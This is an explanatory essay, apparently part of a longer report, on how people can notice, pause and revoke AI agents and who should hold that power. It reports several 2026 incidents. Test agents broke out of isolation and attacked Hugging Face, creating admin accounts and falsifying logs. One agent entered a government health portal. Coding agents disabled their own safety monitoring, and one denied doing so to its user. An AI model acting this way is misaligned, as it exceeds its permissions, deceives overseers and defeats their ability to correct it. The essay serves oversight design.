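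The approval service and the supplier usually run on different systems, so the supplier can't freeze Weber's approval while it processes an order. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation for one exact order, which the approval service issues and the supplier uses up as it accepts the order. If Weber revokes her approval between those two steps, the reservation still works until it expires. With a 30-second reservation and clocks that are each off by up to one second, the supplier could accept the order up to 32 seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. Closing this small revocation window would require the two systems to coordinate on every order.

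The reply is right about what a gate needs, but it also concedes the critics' main point. A revoked credential stops an action only if something checks it before the action becomes final. The company therefore needs both good credentials and later checks, and if its credentials are already good, it should probably invest next in the checks.

### What nobody can stop or prove

No gate can undo a completed action, such as sending an email. If the parcel has left, the company can ask to return it, but the return is a new transaction that needs its own authority and may fail. Khan's gate can also leave a job half done. If a payment reserves money in one step and collects it in another, refusing the second step leaves the money reserved until somebody releases it.

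If a service reports nothing, a company also has no way to confirm that revocation stopped an agent's work. Suppose a supplier accepts orders but offers no way to check their status, block them or learn when they expire. The supplier may have discarded the agent's last order or may be about to ship it. No method can distinguish the two cases from outside, so the company can only report the outcome as indeterminate. Similarly, nobody can make a gateway act on a revocation while it is cut off from the network.

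The practical response is to delay the point at which actions become final. The supplier could hold the agent's orders for ten minutes and check the grant again before charging the company. Weber's revocation at 2 p.m. would then stop up to €216,000 of orders that the supplier had accepted since 1:50. A laboratory can usually wait an extra ten minutes for pipette tips. Where a delay would do harm, or the action cannot be reversed, the company should require a person's approval first or not give the agent that power.

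## Whether people can use the control in time, and who should hold it

A ten-minute hold on the purchasing agent's orders helps only if somebody spots the problem in that time. To stop the agent, Anna Weber must notice that something is wrong, have the authority to act, and have a working control and enough time to use it before the harm can't be undone.

Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. Weber may see an odd invoice at 7 p.m. and find that only the administrator, who has gone home, can revoke the agent. The administrator may be able to revoke it but see no reason to, because the orders look normal to him. A stop command may let a parallel action through, as Khan found in common agent frameworks. Or everybody may react promptly but still be too late, because the agent needed only three seconds to act.

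### How the delays add up

A faulty agent can go on acting for a total time of

*E* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *W*

where *t*₁ is the time until somebody notices, *t*₂ is the time that person then takes to decide, and *W* is the revocation window.

Suppose a doctored product page leads the purchasing agent to place one wrong order of €1,800 every ten minutes, day and night. The loss averages €3 a second. These orders are far less frequent than those of the agent that ordered every five seconds, and much harder to notice.

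| Time to notice | Time to decide | Revocation window | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 minutes | 1 hour | €273,600 |
| 1 day | 20 minutes | 40 seconds | €262,920 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour | €25,200 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 seconds | €14,520 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 hour | €11,160 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 40 seconds | €480 |

If the company takes a day to notice, replacing one-hour tokens with a 40-second heartbeat cuts the loss by about 4%. Noticing within an hour cuts it by about 91%, even with one-hour tokens. The heartbeat becomes valuable once people are quick, and in the last two rows it cuts the loss from €11,160 to €480.

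Nobody at the company will notice a wrong order within a minute at three in the morning. The fast rows therefore hold only if software watches the agent and either pauses it or wakes somebody. Such software also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of orders, this agent will cause one or two false alarms a day, which Weber can handle. A hundred such agents would cause 144 a day, and whoever receives them will soon start dismissing them.

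A spending cap protects the company while nobody is watching. If Weber had given the agent a total budget of €10,000, the agent would have run out of money after five wrong orders, less than an hour after the first.

### Approving each action or approving a mandate

The company could instead have Weber approve every order. A slow decision would then delay the order rather than lose the company money, because a gate like Khan's holds the action until she decides. Khan expects such decisions to take seconds to minutes, and says the gate can't ensure that people decide well or stay alert. Automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes, is a known problem in other kinds of supervision.

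The workload alone rules out having a person check every order from a fast agent. If Weber needs 30 seconds to check an order, the slow agent's 144 orders take her 72 minutes a day. The agent that orders every five seconds would need 144 hours of checking a day, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts.

Usage figures for coding agents suggest how people respond to this kind of load. Anthropic said in a March 2026 engineering post that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the company published a month earlier, found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

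These figures are consistent with approval fatigue but don't prove it. A 93% approval rate would be right if 93% of the requests were harmless, and neither publication shows how many bad requests people approved. The rise in interruptions suggests that some experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A company could measure how often its staff approve bad orders by planting faulty ones among the real ones, with the supplier's agreement.

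Some vendors want a stronger check on who is approving. Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI* describes a product from the company Token that requires an authorised person to use a biometric device to approve actions such as sending money or deleting data. Token's chief executive, Kevin Surace, contrasts this "deterministic" check with using AI to watch AI. Requiring a fingerprint makes it hard for anyone else to approve orders in Weber's name, but if she has to give one 144 times a day, she will probably stop reading the orders.

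With a standing mandate, she sets the limits once, when she has time to think about them. The weakness is that orders below her €3,000 threshold go through without her seeing them. A mandate is still better than individual approval for routine purchases, provided it has a total budget as well as a limit per order. If the company requires individual approval only for the few actions that are hard to reverse, she gets three or four requests a day and has a realistic chance of noticing a strange one.

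### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on these delays comes from incidents in 2026. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, based its investigation on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

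The agents chose their own names. One named itself after its assigned task, and a later agent with the same task picked a variation so that others could tell them apart. The names helped investigators trace who had organised the work. But they were of no use to Hugging Face, because exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code, as the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes.

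When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind the agents, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, and OpenAI could end the test runs and shut down the models. But cancelling the identities that OpenAI had given its agents would not have been enough, because the agents had made new ones. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on one of OpenAI's own servers.

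The response was delayed by the time it took to notice the activity and understand it. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff saw unusual activity on that server, opened a security incident and rebuilt it. Three days later, the agents were using the rebuilt server to communicate. They first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

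The delay was about 58 hours. Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during that time, but nobody raised their priority or connected them. A 40-second revocation window would have made up 0.02% of the delay.

OpenAI took longer. An alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, as Willison describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, 15 days after its staff had first seen something odd. It had shut down the main family of models by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

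OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises this wording and says the honest word was "should". METR didn't examine how OpenAI responded, so the dates of that response come from OpenAI's own account.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. Even so, a responder deciding which of a thousand agents to stop shouldn't rely on an agent's own record of what it did.

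OpenAI has since set a target for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. The second rule is more useful because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop. OpenAI is also building a way to end test runs automatically when nobody answers. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though a system that engineers improved after studying an attack ought to catch that attack.

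### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

According to the company's email to Services Australia, the agent used no private account or password, so the agency had no credential to revoke. The agency could only have blocked the traffic or closed the portal, but it hadn't noticed anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a government inquiry will examine why its systems missed the breach. No published account covers whether the agent identified itself to the portal.

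Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

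By then there was probably no agent left to stop. Information Age's timeline has no entry between the breach and OpenAI's review, and a research task of this kind would normally have ended within hours or days. The delay still mattered because anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could have exploited it in the meantime.

Both sides had procedures that allowed the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI publishes incidents affecting third parties on its "Slow Track" for security reasons. Security may be a good reason to delay telling the public, but it doesn't explain a month's delay in telling the victim. Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

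A verified identity might have helped here. If the agent had presented a credential naming its operator and a staffed emergency contact, a suspicious administrator at the portal would have known whom to call. A directory listing the same kind of contact for services would have given OpenAI a better address than a public inbox. Neither the credential nor the directory would have helped anyone notice the breach in June.

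### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases with no outside victim. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes agents doing ordinary engineering work inside the company. A researcher had told one agent not to post messages while it searched a chat system. The agent eventually took this as a reason to suppress automatic safety alerts, although its own sub-agent had warned against it. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

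The second agent's job was to make a program match a reference version. The reference had no safety monitor, so the agent removed the monitor from the program. When the user asked whether it had done this, the agent said it hadn't.

OpenAI knew whose agents these were, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that ending the runs would have been difficult. But the people in charge lacked the information that would have made them want to end them. OpenAI didn't give either case the severity rating that calls in its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first case to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October, but neither news report says how long the monitoring was off.

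The second case also shows how a limit can weaken as agents pass it on. The agent had instructions from another agent never to disable the monitor. When it handed the work to a sub-agent, it wrote that monitoring should be "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both then treated that wording as permission to disable the monitor. A signed grant that a sub-agent can only narrow would have preserved the prohibition, if someone had written the prohibition into the grant and a program outside the agents had enforced it.

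OpenAI says the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. It has changed the automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require evidence of adequate monitoring for every category of work and to shut down anything that falls short. The plan would matter most for programs that agents start themselves, because in several other cases OpenAI was monitoring the agent but not the new deployment that the agent had launched.

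A human who supervises an agent should therefore get alerts through a channel that the agent can't edit. The instrument maker could have its suppliers send order confirmations straight to Weber, and treat a day when none arrive as a fault to investigate.

People sometimes catch problems early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more control. The conditions were favourable because there were few users and one company controlled the model, the machines and the accounts.

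### Who should be able to revoke

In the purchasing example, five parties could hold some power to stop the agent.

| Holder | What it can withdraw | What it is well placed to notice | How it might misuse or neglect the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (Weber) | The authority she granted | Orders she never wanted | She may be asleep, or may approve without reading |
| Operator (the company) | The agent's credentials and its process | Odd activity in its own systems | It may keep a profitable agent running |
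| Developer of the model | The model, for every customer | The same fault at many customers | It may cut off a customer over a dispute |
| Service (the supplier) | Access to its own systems | Unusual orders | It may shut out a rival's agents |
| State | A registration or legal permission | Complaints from many victims | It may silence critics |

The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for having more than one holder. Hugging Face cut the agents off a week before OpenAI knew they were OpenAI's. If OpenAI alone had been able to revoke their access, the agents might have kept it for that extra week. But only OpenAI could stop them from attacking somebody else, so the response needed both companies' powers.

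Having more holders also makes it more likely that somebody notices a fault in time. If each of three parties independently had a 50% chance of spotting a fault within an hour, the chance that at least one did would be 87.5%. In practice, the parties often rely on the same logs or monitoring product, so the gain would be smaller.

Mistakes add up in the same way. If each of the three parties had a 1% chance a year of wrongly stopping the agent, the combined risk would be almost 3%. That hardly matters for pipette tips, but a hospital whose agent schedules operations would have good reason to object, particularly if the party that made the mistake bore none of the consequences.

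People worry more about deliberate misuse. Blycha and colleagues discuss requiring agents to be listed in their proposed registry before they can take part in the economy. Under such a rule, an official could hamper a newspaper's reporting by removing its research agents from the registry, without banning any articles. A court could reverse the decision, but perhaps only after the election that the newspaper was covering.

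A single supplier can also leave people helpless without meaning to. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the attack logs looked like an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. Although the filters didn't revoke the investigators' access, the effect was the same as if a developer had done so, because they lost a tool they needed during an emergency.

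Each party's power should be no wider than its role. Weber can end what she authorised, and the supplier can refuse orders without deciding for other suppliers. Any one party should be able to impose a short pause, perhaps for an hour. Threshold signing requires several parties to agree, but one is enough here because a short pause is usually easy to undo. A longer ban should need a stated reason, a second party's agreement and a quick route of appeal. An agent that can't safely stop, such as the one cooling the sample freezer, would keep only the permission it needs for that task.

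### When a developer's control counts as a risk

The developer's power is the most contested of the five. On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

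The argument has some force whatever one thinks of the dispute. An army that depends on a model has to consider what happens if the developer changes or withdraws it during an operation. The instrument maker has the same problem on a smaller scale, since all its agents would stop at once if its model vendor closed the account.

The opposing argument is that the same influence lets a developer fix or withdraw a dangerous model. OpenAI ended the July incident by shutting down a family of models and locking away their weights. If customers had held their own copies, OpenAI would have had to persuade each of them to do the same. A customer that insists on a model nobody else can change or withdraw also becomes responsible for noticing its faults.

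The ruling doesn't settle who should hold this power. It concerns one company and one customer with unusual needs. In August, a federal court in California had already found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling will still encourage large customers to ask for contracts that limit what a developer can change or switch off. A reasonable contract would require notice and a fallback model for ordinary withdrawals, and let the developer act immediately only when it has evidence of serious danger.

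### Agents outside any scheme

These controls assume that somebody issued the agent's identity. But anyone can download a capable model, run it on a rented computer and never register it. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They also warn of unregistered agents that copy themselves, and cite research that Anthropic published in October on whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre.

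An issuer cannot stop an agent by revoking a credential that it never issued. A state can punish the person who runs such an agent, if it can find that person. Beyond that, control depends on whether relying parties refuse to deal with the agent, and Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

The pipette supplier can practically refuse to ship on credit to any program that doesn't present a valid grant from a known company, so an unregistered agent gets nothing worth stealing. The agent may still pose as a person and fill in the web form with a stolen login. To make that less rewarding, the supplier can phone customers to confirm new delivery addresses and apply the same spending limits to people as to agents. Refusing credit would also lose the supplier some honest customers whose agents belong to no scheme, though it might offer them prepayment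 instead.

The choice is harder for a public statistics portal, because it exists so that anyone can read the figures, and asking every visitor for a credential would defeat that purpose. Its operator has to assume that some anonymous visitors are capable agents that won't give up when they're blocked. Services Australia could let every visitor download the published tables and keep its non-public files on a separate server that the portal can't reach.
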